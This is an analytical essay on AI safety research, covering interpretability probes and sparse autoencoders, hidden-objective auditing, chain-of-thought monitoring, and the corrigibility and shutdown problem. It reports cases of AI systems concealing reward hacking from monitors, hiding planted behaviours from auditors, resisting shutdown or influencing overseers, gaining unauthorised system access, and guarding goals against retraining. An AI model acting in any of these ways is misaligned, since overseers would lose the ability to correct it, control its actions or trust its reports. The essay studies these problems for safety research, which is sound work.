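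The debate theorem only partly meets the longtermist's standard. It covers any strategy a dishonest prover might choose within the computing limits, but the estimator wins only on average, and the goal of training is to answer almost all questions correctly. A system could meet that goal and still give a disastrous answer to one rare question. A longtermist would therefore also want other safeguards, such as monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

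The views also differ on which systems to test. A sceptic would learn most from trials in which working programmers and doctors oversee the models they use today. Someone who expects superhuman systems, whether they care about the far future or only about the next twenty years, needs methods that still work when no person can do the task. Nobody can test that directly yet, so researchers rely on proofs and on experiments in which small models supervise larger ones.

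None of these methods determines whose judgment counts as correct. The debate theorems model human judgment as an "oracle", whose answers the proofs take as given. In Gabriel and Keeling's tenant-screening case, debate could confirm that the software does what the landlord wants, but a rights theorist would want the judge to consider the applicants' claims too. Longtermists also have to choose whose judgment to use, because a method that faithfully amplifies a dictator's judgment could help make his rule permanent.

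## Understanding how models reach their outputs

Two models can give the same answer for different reasons. One lender's model may reject a loan application because the applicant is deep in debt, while another rejects it because of a postcode that stands in for ethnicity. A model may also behave well because training gave it good aims, or only because it predicts that its output will be graded. Interpretability researchers study the computation that produced an answer, whereas critique and debate mostly test the answer itself.

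### Probes, features and circuits

A language model represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called *activations*, which it updates through a series of layers. In Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, each list has 3,584 numbers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, so researchers look for patterns across many.

The simplest tool is a probe. To build one that detects harmful requests, researchers take these steps:

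1. They collect requests that people have labelled harmful or harmless.
2. They run the model on each request and record the activations at one layer.
3. They find a weight for each number, so that the weighted sum is high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones.
4. They apply the same weights to new requests.

Running a probe takes very little extra compute, because the model produces the activations anyway. But someone has to know what to look for and have examples of it.

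A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small separate network that learns to rewrite a list of activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f<sub>1</sub>d<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub>d<sub>2</sub> + … + f<sub>n</sub>d<sub>n</sub>

Here x is the list of activations and b is a constant. Each d is a fixed pattern, known as a feature, and each f is a number, zero or above, for how strongly that feature is present. Training makes the following total as small as possible:

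reconstruction error + λ × (f<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub> + … + f<sub>n</sub>)

The first term grows when the sum loses information about x. The second grows when many features are active at once, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. A dictionary may hold 131,000 features, with only a small fraction active on any one word. Researchers read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label, such as "question marks". The second term also pushes each f below its proper value. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) reduced this distortion by changing the autoencoder's design in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*.

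Circuit tracing links features into an account of how a model reached a particular answer. *WASD* (2026) describes Anthropic's version. Researchers first replace parts of the model with more interpretable components trained to approximate the originals. They then run this replacement model on a single prompt and draw an "attribution graph", in which each point is a feature and each weighted arrow shows how strongly one feature influences another. In an example that Anthropic published in 2025, the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph led from features for Dallas to features for Texas and on to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

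That last step matters because the graph describes the replacement, which may differ from the real model. Earlier researchers relied on such interventions throughout, but *ADAG* (2026) explains that they take a lot of computation, so newer methods estimate the effect of each change mathematically. It also cites a 2026 result that circuits made of a model's own neurons can be about as compact as circuits made of autoencoder features, so researchers may not always need the dictionary. Labelling the features used to take a lot of human work, but *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to do it.

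### A practical test of sparse autoencoders

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether features help with a task that people outside the field care about. The task was to detect prompts in which the user intends harm, even if they include a jailbreak, text designed to get past a model's refusals. The researchers expected a detector with a few meaningful features to recognize harmful intent, whereas an ordinary probe, with its thousands of weights, might learn accidental patterns in the training examples and fail on new ones.

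The detectors were trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other collections, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat an alarming sentence in capitals.

Given one harmful and one harmless prompt from the new collections, the ordinary probe would score the harmful one higher about 99.9% of the time. A detector with a single feature could not fit the training prompts. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on new ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. A probe that used the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations also did worse on new prompts, so the autoencoder was losing relevant information.

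The features did help the researchers find a fault in their data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts was one for question marks, because only the harmless collection contained questions. Fixing this also helped the ordinary probe, so the comparison is slightly unfair to the autoencoders.

Most other tests had similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on many datasets, and features rarely did better except where the labels were badly corrupted or, perhaps, examples were scarce. Smith and colleagues mention one exception, a study at Anthropic of biology-related misuse, in which features had a slight advantage. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether autoencoders find the true features at all. Nobody knows the true features of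 a real model, so the test used artificial data with known ones, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose, but the result is a reason not to assume that a readable feature is a real one.

The DeepMind team stopped giving priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders, though it kept them as a tool for exploring strange behaviour.

### Searching for an unknown behaviour

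The probe did better on harmful requests partly because the researchers had thousands of labelled examples. Nobody has a similar collection of actual cases of a model scheming. An auditor may not know what kind of hidden aim to look for.

Anthropic simulated this problem in 2025 with an "auditing game". One team trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and other teams tried to discover it. *AuditBench* (2026) turns the same idea into a repeatable test. It consists of 56 language models that have hidden behaviours, some subtle and some obvious, and are trained not to confess them. An AI agent audits the models, and the researchers compare how often it succeeds with different tools.

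Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with "black-box" tools, which use only what goes into a model and what comes out. The most effective of these used other models to write varied prompts for the model being audited. Some tools that worked well on their own did not improve the agent's results. Models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents were much easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations. Training a model more effectively not to admit its behaviour made every audit harder.

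This result is disappointing for anyone who funds interpretability to catch deceptive models, but it is not decisive, because prompting reveals a planted behaviour only if some prompt triggers it. A model that misbehaves only when a rare opportunity arises might behave well in any number of conversations, and an auditor would then need evidence from the model's internals. It is not known whether today's tools would provide that evidence.

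### Full reverse-engineering or useful tools

Some researchers hope to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, as a programmer might reconstruct a finished program's source code. With a complete account of a model, they could show that it has no hidden goal, which is much stronger than searching for one and finding nothing.

Smith and colleagues think sparse autoencoders are far from this, and are unsure that a model contains a single true set of concepts to find. One known flaw is "feature absorption", in which a feature for a general concept stays inactive in cases that a more specific feature covers. For example, a feature for words beginning with S might stay inactive on "short" because "short" has its own feature. An examiner who relied on the general feature would not know that it had missed those cases. Smith and colleagues still argue that an imperfect tool can help people debug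 a model or detect deception, and that a very promising method should already be able to do something new.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which the DeepMind team published in December 2025, recommends that researchers pick a measurable task that stands in for a real safety problem and try the simplest methods first, such as asking the model or reading its reasoning. They should invent something more complicated only when those fail. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, supports this approach in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) by citing Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet can tell that it is being tested. In that work, steering, which means adding a pattern to the model's activations to push its behaviour in one direction, worked better than more complex methods. Nanda told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become a convert to probes, which he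 called boring but effective.

A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that nobody can say in advance how the most important discoveries will be useful, and gives Newton and Darwin as examples. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability takes extra work but has to compete with black-box methods that don't. The projects that survive are then those that score well, whether or not anyone understands the model better.

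The comparison with Newton considers only research that succeeded, but a funder also has to count the projects that led nowhere. The complaint about scores is more serious, because people can set a measurable task only for a problem they can already recognise, and they may not be able to recognise deception by a system more capable than its examiners. The pragmatists can answer that basic research has not solved that problem either. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* takes a middle position, judging today's autoencoders by how well they do on useful tasks but encouraging people with a promising idea for a more ambitious version to pursue it.

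Positions in this dispute depend more on when people expect dangerous AI systems to arrive than on their moral views. Nanda's team wants to make very advanced AI safe, as many longtermists do, but it prefers practical tools. Someone who expects dangerous systems within five years needs methods that work by then, whatever they think about future generations, while a longtermist who expects them in fifty years has time to wait for basic science.

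### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People can read it without probes or autoencoders, and a second model can monitor it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), with contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, recommends watching this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warns that the opportunity to do so may be fragile. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors do better when they read the reasoning than when they see only a model's actions, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor.

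Training can change what a model writes in its reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results of one small training run from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). That run put direct pressure on the text of the model's reasoning. The model's use of words associated with reward hacking fell by 61%, while the share of hacks it carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

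Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% during the run. If the number of hacks rose by the same proportion, every 100 at the start (11 of them silent) became 126 at the end (46 of them silent). An overseer who counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement while the cheating got worse. In a comparable run in which Google hid the reasoning from the training process, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the silence, although the size or direction of the effect could differ in a larger run. The run with the pressure was not part of any production model.

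Monitoring may become harder even if every developer avoids putting such pressure on written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies two abilities that could make written reasoning less useful, namely solving problems without writing anything down and changing what the reasoning looks like on request. Models that predict text better after their initial training are also better at silent reasoning, and some architectural changes also improve it. Reinforcement learning, and training on text that other models wrote, can increase models' control over their written reasoning. Measuring these abilities is an imperfect substitute for measuring how often a monitor would catch misconduct, but the researchers conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

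Earlier evidence was more encouraging. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that leading models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning, and that more training after the initial stage made them worse at it. The later study found that reinforcement learning can improve this control, so the details of training probably matter. Control also varies between developers. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of it than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test did not exist yet. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, found that many of the properties that make leading models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

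Developers may be able to reverse some of this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own answer. Informativeness is measured by mutual information, which is how much the reasoning reduces a reader's uncertainty about the answer. The training uses no monitor, so the model does not learn to satisfy one. Bakker and Anwar tried the method on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one of them through training against a monitor, and all three improved. However, reasoning can predict an answer well and still omit the motive for it, so the method would not necessarily expose a scheming model.

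### Reasons that do not depend on the far future

The question-mark feature is a small example of debugging. A developer who knows that a model has learned the wrong pattern can fix the data before customers discover the fault. This is equally useful to people who are sceptical about AI takeover.

Discrimination is another reason to study how models reach their outputs. A company can count rejections to find out whether its hiring model rejects more women, but the count does not show which part of the computation is responsible or how to remove it. Kantamneni and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which researchers used circuits of features to find and remove bias in classifiers. They add that successes like this usually involve one closely studied example, and that the comparisons with simpler methods vary in rigour.

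Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that an organisation makes using the output of some high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or sort job applications. The right applies when a decision has legal effects on a person, or affects them to a similar degree, and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This fits a rights-based view, because the claim belongs to one identifiable person and does not depend on how many others benefit.

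Investigators need explanations too. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) describe how OpenAI's internal agents gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and of OpenAI itself. They argue that AI systems people cannot monitor undermine accountability. After a break-in, the victims and the courts want to know what the agents were trying to do and who should have stopped them.

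### Whether one technique can meet every standard

These purposes call for different kinds of success.

| Purpose | What counts as success | What suits it today |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a deceptive model | The examiner finds a hidden aim that the model tries to conceal | Several methods together, none of them reliable alone |
| Explaining one decision | The person affected gets the true reasons in a form they can contest | Rerunning the case with details changed, and an account of what people decided |
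| Improving a product | Fewer faults for the money | Probes, and features for checking data |

A probe can work well in a product and still be unsuitable for other uses. Suppose one catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and one request in 10,000 is harmful. Among a million requests, it catches 99 of the 100 harmful ones but also flags about 10,000 harmless ones. That can be good enough for a company that sends every flagged request to a slower check. But if the company closes a customer's account because of the flag, the customer doesn't learn why, and about 99 in 100 of the people flagged have done nothing wrong. Probes for deception are also limited by their training examples, because a probe that detects lies staged by researchers may not detect a lie that a model tells for its own purposes.

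A rejected borrower could do little with an attribution graph, although it seems well suited to Article 86 because it covers a single output. The graph is a map of features that approximates the lender's model, and the decision may also have depended on a fixed rule or a bank employee. It would help the borrower more to know that the same application would have succeeded with £3,000 less debt. The lender can find this out without interpretability, by changing the debt figure and running the model again. Repeated tests like this are much weaker evidence about a deceptive model, which might recognise a test and change its behaviour.

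Written reasoning is the easiest of these to read, but it can be unreliable as an explanation for the borrower. A model that rejected her for her postcode might have written only about her debts. A developer looking for common faults can use reasoning that is accurate most of the time, but the borrower needs it to be accurate in her case.

Fully reverse-engineering a model, if anyone achieved it, would come closest to serving all three purposes. The lender would still have to explain the result in terms the borrower could use. A company that wants fewer bugs would rarely pay for it when a probe would be enough.

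### The verdict on each part

The table considers a longtermist who funds interpretability to find hidden goals before a system can take control.

| Part | The longtermist funder's version | Present-generation view | Rights-based view | Sceptical view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | The measured results of probes, autoencoders and monitors | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| Motivation | A capable model might hide its goals | Stands | Stands | Changes target |
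| Priority | Above most other causes | Less weight | Changes target | Less weight |
| Success criterion | No dangerous goal escapes the examiners | Changes target | Changes target | Changes target |

The findings stand as long as researchers keep the labels separate from the measurements. Researchers can measure which texts activate a feature, but calling it "the model's deception feature" is an interpretation, and people who fear deception may accept it too readily.

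Anyone who thinks a model's hidden goal could endanger people alive now has reason to study how models reach their outputs, even without longtermist premises. A rights theorist can add that people deserve reasons for decisions about them. Someone sceptical of AI takeover would still want this work, but to find bugs and bias.

As with oversight, a sceptical donor could leave probes to the companies that profit from them, and would have little reason to put full reverse-engineering of models ahead of other basic science. On a rights-based view, people already affected by automated decisions have the first claim on the money, and much of what they need is better explanations and records from the organisations that use the models.

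The success criterion changes under every rival view. Someone who counts only the living might accept a small chance that a dangerous goal goes unnoticed if the system would also save lives. A sceptic would ask whether the tool finds more faults than an ordinary test at the same price. A rights theorist would require that a person refused a loan receive an explanation that is true of her own case, however well the method performs on average.

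## Keeping AI systems open to correction and shutdown

If examiners miss a dangerous goal before release, people can still limit the damage by stopping the system and retraining it, provided the system doesn't interfere. Turner's theorem gives one reason to think it might, since an agent can achieve most goals better while it is running. Corrigibility researchers therefore look for a design that gives a capable system no reason to interfere.

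### The shutdown problem

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gave the field its name and its standard puzzle. The paper defines a corrigible system as one that accepts correction, does not deceive its programmers, repairs a broken safety device or reports the fault, and builds other systems only if people can correct those too.

To make this precise, they imagine an agent with a shutdown button. They did not expect engineers to install literal buttons, but the case is small enough to analyse mathematically. The agent maximises expected utility, and they look for a utility function, or way of scoring outcomes, that produces five kinds of behaviour:

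1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It does not try to stop anyone from pressing it.
3. It does not press the button itself or get someone else to.
4. It builds new agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Giving an agent points for shutting down is the obvious approach, but it can give the agent a reason to influence whether the button is pressed. Suppose the agent expects 100 points from its normal work. If shutting down earns 10, it gains by blocking the button, and if shutting down earns 500, it gains by getting someone to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming.

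Soares and colleagues also reject a penalty for blocking the button, because the agent would still gain from any way of blocking it that the penalty didn't cover. They compare the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. Making the agent uncertain about its goal is not enough either. An agent that aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction might not know whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

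### Why compensating the agent fell short

Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors, had proposed a cleverer method, "utility indifference", which pays the agent exactly what it loses by shutting down. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent's score is

- U<sub>N</sub> if nobody presses the button, and
- U<sub>S</sub> + f if somebody does.

U<sub>N</sub> measures success at the normal task, and U<sub>S</sub> measures how well the agent shuts down. The compensation f is the expected value of U<sub>N</sub> if the shutdown button is not pressed, minus the expected value of U<sub>S</sub> if it is. If the agent expects 100 points from its work and 10 from shutting down, f is 90. Adding f to the shutdown score means the agent expects 100 points whether or not the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues proved that this agent shuts down on command and will not accept even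 a tiny loss to make a press more or less likely.

Unfortunately, the agent will not make even a small effort to keep the button working either. Suppose it is writing software for the heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machines stop on command would take slightly more effort. If the agent skips that step, a shutdown would go much worse and U<sub>S</sub> would fall, but f would rise to offset this. The agent therefore skips the step, however dangerous the result.

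Compensation also gives the agent an incentive to have its button pressed after bad luck. Suppose the agent will score 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the unpressed case is worth 10, and compensation makes the pressed case worth 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, although heads is no more likely than before. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news". An agent that could not reach its own button might commit to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that people would press the button.

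They concluded that nobody had a solution. Even defining shutdown was difficult, because an agent that stopped immediately when halfway through constructing a building could endanger people.

### Why useful agents care when they stop

In *The shutdown problem*, Elliott Thornley (2024) proves three theorems showing that the difficulty extends beyond agents that maximise expected utility. The theorems apply to agents that meet some ordinary-looking conditions, the most important being that their preferences are complete. For any two options, an agent with complete preferences either prefers one or is exactly indifferent, and if it is indifferent, the slightest improvement to either option creates a preference.

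An agent whose job is to discover facts might run for a short or a long time and discover between zero and five facts in either case, which gives 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent is indifferent between three facts in a short run and three in a long run, it must prefer four facts in a long run to three in a short one. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run, so at most six of the 36 pairs are ties. In the remaining pairs, of which there are at least 30, the agent prefers one run to another that ends at a different time.

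Another of the theorems shows that an agent preferring the outcome in which the button stays unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one preferring the opposite will try to cause a press. The remaining theorem shows that any agent that will sometimes accept less now for more later will also, in some cases, accept less now to control the button later. More patient agents will give up more.

Developers want agents that can tell better results from worse ones and work towards distant rewards. The theorems imply that both qualities make shutdown harder to guarantee. The theorems also help researchers search for a solution, because a safe agent must violate at least one of their conditions.

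### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley proposes to give up completeness. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also favours incomplete preferences. It models an AI that tries to satisfy a person's preferences and receives both shutdown instructions and information about those preferences.

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes a third line of defence. Developers will first try to make an agent do what people want, and then to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown. Both aims depend on complicated human judgments. For example, avoiding shutdown by manipulating the user counts as resisting, but avoiding it by pleasing the user does not. Thornley wants a simpler condition that developers could train even if they failed at the first two aims.

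His condition is "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST. A trajectory is one possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until people shut the agent down. The agent may prefer a ten-step life in which it earns $5 to one in which it earns $3. But it has no preference between any ten-step life and any twenty-step life, however much it earns in either.

"Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. In Thornley's example, someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint.

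This seems to imply that the agent would decide at random whether to resist shutdown. Thornley answers that in the real world, a competent agent never knows exactly how long it will run, so resisting makes a later shutdown more likely without guaranteeing it. He also assumes that a competent agent will not give up anything to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference between them. For example, you would not bribe a shopkeeper to rig a prize wheel if you didn't care which prize you won. From these premises he proves "Neutrality", meaning that the agent never gives up anything just to change when people are likely to shut it down.

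In his main example, the agent cares only about making paperclips, and resisting shutdown costs it one paperclip.

| Action | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% | 1 | 3 |
| Resist shutdown | 10% | 0 | 2 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown, because resisting gives it 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 expected paperclips, while allowing shutdown gives it 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. A neutral agent compares the two actions separately at each length. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip at both lengths, so it does, even though its goal is useless to people.

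Neutrality gives no answer when one action is better for a short life and the other for a long one. With some further conditions on consistent choice, Thornley derives a stronger principle, "Neutrality+". The agent chooses X over Y if

Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l)

Here u(X | l) is the expected utility of X if the agent's life has length l, and the sum covers every possible length. The probability of each length does not appear in the formula. Suppose an agent can earn either $1 now or $3 later. With each length weighted equally, the first option scores 1 + 1 = 2 across the two possible lengths and the second scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent waits for the $3. It behaves like a person who saves money but would not hire a bodyguard, because they are certain that nothing they do will affect when they die.

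### Training agents with two coins

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested a way to train for POST in gridworlds, which are small mazes of square cells. In one of them, the agent has two moves before shutdown, enough to reach a coin worth 2. If it steps on a button, it gets an extra move and can reach a coin worth 4. An agent whose reward equals the value of its coins will always press the button. The researchers instead wanted an agent that presses it half the time and takes the best available coin either way.

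The agent plays the same maze many times without remembering earlier rounds. Its reward in each round is

λ<sup>a − (i − 1)/k</sup> × c/m

In this formula, c is the value of the coin the agent collects, and m is the most it could have collected in a run of the length it chose. The variable i is the round number, k is the number of possible lengths, and a is the number of earlier rounds that had the chosen length. λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

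Dividing by m removes the advantage of a longer run. Ignoring a discount for later coins, taking the 2-coin in a short run earns 2/2 and taking the 4-coin in a long run earns 4/4, while pressing the button and then taking the 2-coin earns only 2/4. The other factor discourages repeating the same length. With λ at 0.9, the factor is 1 in the first round. In the second round, it is 0.9<sup>0.5</sup> (about 0.95) for repeating the length and 0.9<sup>−0.5</sup> (about 1.05) for switching. After two rounds of the same length, it is 0.90 for a third and 1.11 for a switch. The agent would do best by alternating, but it cannot remember its last choice, so its best policy is to choose between the lengths at random with equal probability.

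Cullen and colleagues measured usefulness and neutrality. *Usefulness* is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. *Neutrality* is the entropy of its choice of length, −Σ p log<sub>2</sub> p, where p is the probability of each length. With two lengths, neutrality is 0 for an agent that always picks the same one and 1 for an agent that picks each equally often.

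They trained agents with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 new ones. They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 400 written versions of the two-coin problem and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Agent | Usefulness with ordinary reward | Usefulness with new reward | Neutrality with new reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
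| A2C | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.96 |

Every agent with the ordinary reward scored zero for neutrality. The new reward also raised usefulness on unfamiliar mazes, by 11% for PPO and 18% for A2C, which surprised the researchers. They suspect that choosing at random kept the agents from memorising the training mazes. Neutrality was still far from perfect, since a score of 0.75 with two lengths corresponds to choosing one of them about 79% of the time.

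The most revealing test involved shutdown. In 100 written scenarios, the language model could either influence a human overseer or leave oversight intact. Influencing the overseer reduced oversight and raised the model's expected reward, but leaving oversight intact was better for any given length of run. The model with the ordinary reward influenced the overseer 91% of the time, compared with 47% for the model with the new reward. This is a large drop, but a neutral agent would never have influenced the overseer. One would expect a rate of about 47% from a model that had learned to pick a length at random but had not learned to stop sacrificing reward at each length for a longer run. The step from POST to Neutrality, on which Thornley's safety argument depends, therefore has little experimental support so far.

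Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their mazes, at most five cells wide, and their multiple-choice questions are far simpler than the work of real agents. They plan to test agents that operate computers. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds that neutrality removes one source of resistance to shutdown, the gain an agent expects from running longer. An agent that resisted for some other reason could still be dangerous.

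### Objections to incomplete preferences

Some philosophers think that incomplete preferences make an agent easy to exploit. Someone might prefer mint with chocolate chips to plain mint but have no preference between either one and pistachio. They might then swap mint with chocolate chips for pistachio, and pistachio for plain mint, and end up with something worse than they started with. A clever agent might notice this danger and complete its preferences, which would bring back the shutdown problem. Thornley replies that the agent can protect itself by making a plan and keeping to it. Critics call this irrational because it lets past choices affect present ones, but an engineer only needs the agent to be able to behave this way.

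John Wentworth raises a subtler problem in *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*. Suppose an agent expects people to press the button in 50 of 100 possible situations. In the other 50, it expects 25 good results and 25 poor ones. It could press the button itself in the 25 poor cases, and stop people from pressing it in 25 cases where it would then get a good result. The button is still pressed in 50 situations, so the overall chance of shutdown is unchanged. But the agent has taken away people's choice of when to shut it down, and the button was meant to give them that choice.

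Thornley answered in the discussion of Wentworth's post that this process can only create preferences where the agent had none. A neutral agent already prefers not to resist, because resisting uses time and computing power, so the process would not change that preference. Wentworth was reasonably optimistic about finding a solution, but doubted that a new decision rule alone would be enough. Thornley's answer also assumes that the agent has thoroughly learned Neutrality, and the overseer test gives no reason to expect that yet.

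Thornley concedes that his agents can manage the news, as Armstrong's do. In one of his examples, an agent that keeps running will earn more if a coin lands heads. Before the toss, it can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the coin lands heads. Under Neutrality+, the agent would build the robot if it were free. Thornley thinks such arrangements will usually cost too much to be worthwhile, but on his figures, where the agent earns between $2 and $5 in total, it would still build a robot that cost 40 cents. A software agent might be able to write a program for the same purpose very cheaply.

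A neutral agent is also reckless. Suppose it can earn $1 honestly, with a 1% chance of early shutdown, or steal $2, with a 99% chance of early shutdown. If it isn't shut down early, it earns another $100 either way. Working honestly is worth about $100 in expectation and stealing about $3, but the agent steals, because stealing earns a dollar more whether or not it is shut down early. In *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution*, Thornley argues that this is unavoidable, because if an agent cared only about money and would give up a dollar to avoid a likely shutdown, it would also give up a dollar to disable its off switch.

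His remedy is to shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing. That is reasonable when people can undo the harm, as they usually can with a stolen dollar. It is much less reassuring if the agent's first reckless act is to publish a hospital's patient records, because retraining the agent would not make them private again.

The proposal also covers less than Soares and colleagues wanted. An agent might build a factory on top of its off switch because the site was convenient, so Thornley recommends having several switches. If the agent copies itself to get more done, the copies will be neutral too. However, he expects developers would have to train it separately to repair a broken switch. He thinks this training would be easier with a neutral agent, which has nothing to gain from faking a repair to keep itself running.

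### How current models respond to correction

Cullen and colleagues note that leading models have resisted shutdown in several artificial tests. In one of these studies, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish found that unfinished tasks led some of the models to resist. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which cites that study, offers a way to turn an agent's run on any task into a shutdown test.

The finding fits the theory, since an agent cannot finish its task once it is shut down. It is weaker evidence that models care about their own survival, because a model might treat "finish the job" as a more important instruction than "allow shutdown", and a clearer instruction might fix that. Someone who needs the agent to stop cares less about its motive than about whether it stops. Cullen and colleagues think today's agents are too weak to be an immediate threat.

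Retraining is a less visible form of correction than shutdown, and a model could undermine it too. In October 2026 Apollo Research reported that GLM-5.3, a language model, occasionally reasons, without being asked, about how its behaviour during training will affect later models. In the cases Apollo described, the model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. Apollo warned that a model with bad goals could protect them by the same reasoning. Developers would then see the answers they hoped for, even though training hadn't changed what they meant it to change.

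*The Veto Variable* (2026) finds that no result yet settles whether further training makes a model more or less likely to accept correction. It describes Paul Christiano's argument that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown could make a model steadily more willing to accept correction, and contrasts this with Carlsmith's work on scheming, in which a model guards its goals.

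### Who may correct the system

The theorems hold under every moral view because they are mathematical proofs. Wanting an off switch doesn't require longtermism either, since people already expect one on a treadmill or a circular saw. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the American firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes while its staff tried to work out how to stop it.

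The moral views differ on who should be able to correct an AI system or shut it down. Thornley assumes that people all want the same thing, and acknowledges that this is false. In practice, a perfectly corrigible system obeys whoever is able to correct it, which might be a company, a government or someone who has stolen the password.

Longtermists have reasons to want corrigibility and to fear it. A system that nobody can correct might preserve its makers' mistakes forever. Thornley points out that people's wishes may change, and that an off switch would let them replace systems built to serve their old wishes. But a ruler with a completely obedient system could use it to lock in one group's values without relying on officials or soldiers who might disobey. Longtermists should therefore want safeguards beyond obedience, perhaps including rules that make any one group's control temporary.

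On a rights-based view, control over an AI system is a danger even before anyone abuses it. Philosophers such as Philip Pettit call it "domination" when one person can interfere in another's life at will, even if they never do. If one company could change how everyone's medical or legal assistant behaves, its customers would depend on its goodwill, even if it never abused that power. A rights theorist would ask whether the people affected can challenge a correction to the system, and whether a court or regulator can overrule the company.

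One partial answer is to separate the power to stop a system from the power to redirect it. Several independent bodies could each have an off switch, while changing the system's goals would require their agreement. This would make it harder for one group to take over, but any of those bodies could switch off a system that a hospital relied on. Someone who gives moral weight only to people alive now might accept fewer switches if interruptions would kill many people.

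### Whether AI systems have claims of their own

If AI systems can be harmed, they too have something at stake when people correct them. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, but in October 2026 it announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards them, which took effect in November. According to *Business Standard*, the ban covers only extreme cases and excludes ordinary frustration, dark themes in fiction, and research.

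Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, believes that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. TechSpot reported in December 2026 that he also considers efforts to protect their welfare very dangerous. He argues that teaching models during training that their welfare matters will make them very hard to control.

His warning about control could be right even if he is wrong about consciousness. Researchers could test it by comparing how models with and without such training respond to shutdown. The warning is a stronger objection to such training than to a rule for users, because a company can forbid people to torment a model without teaching the model that it is entitled to keep running.

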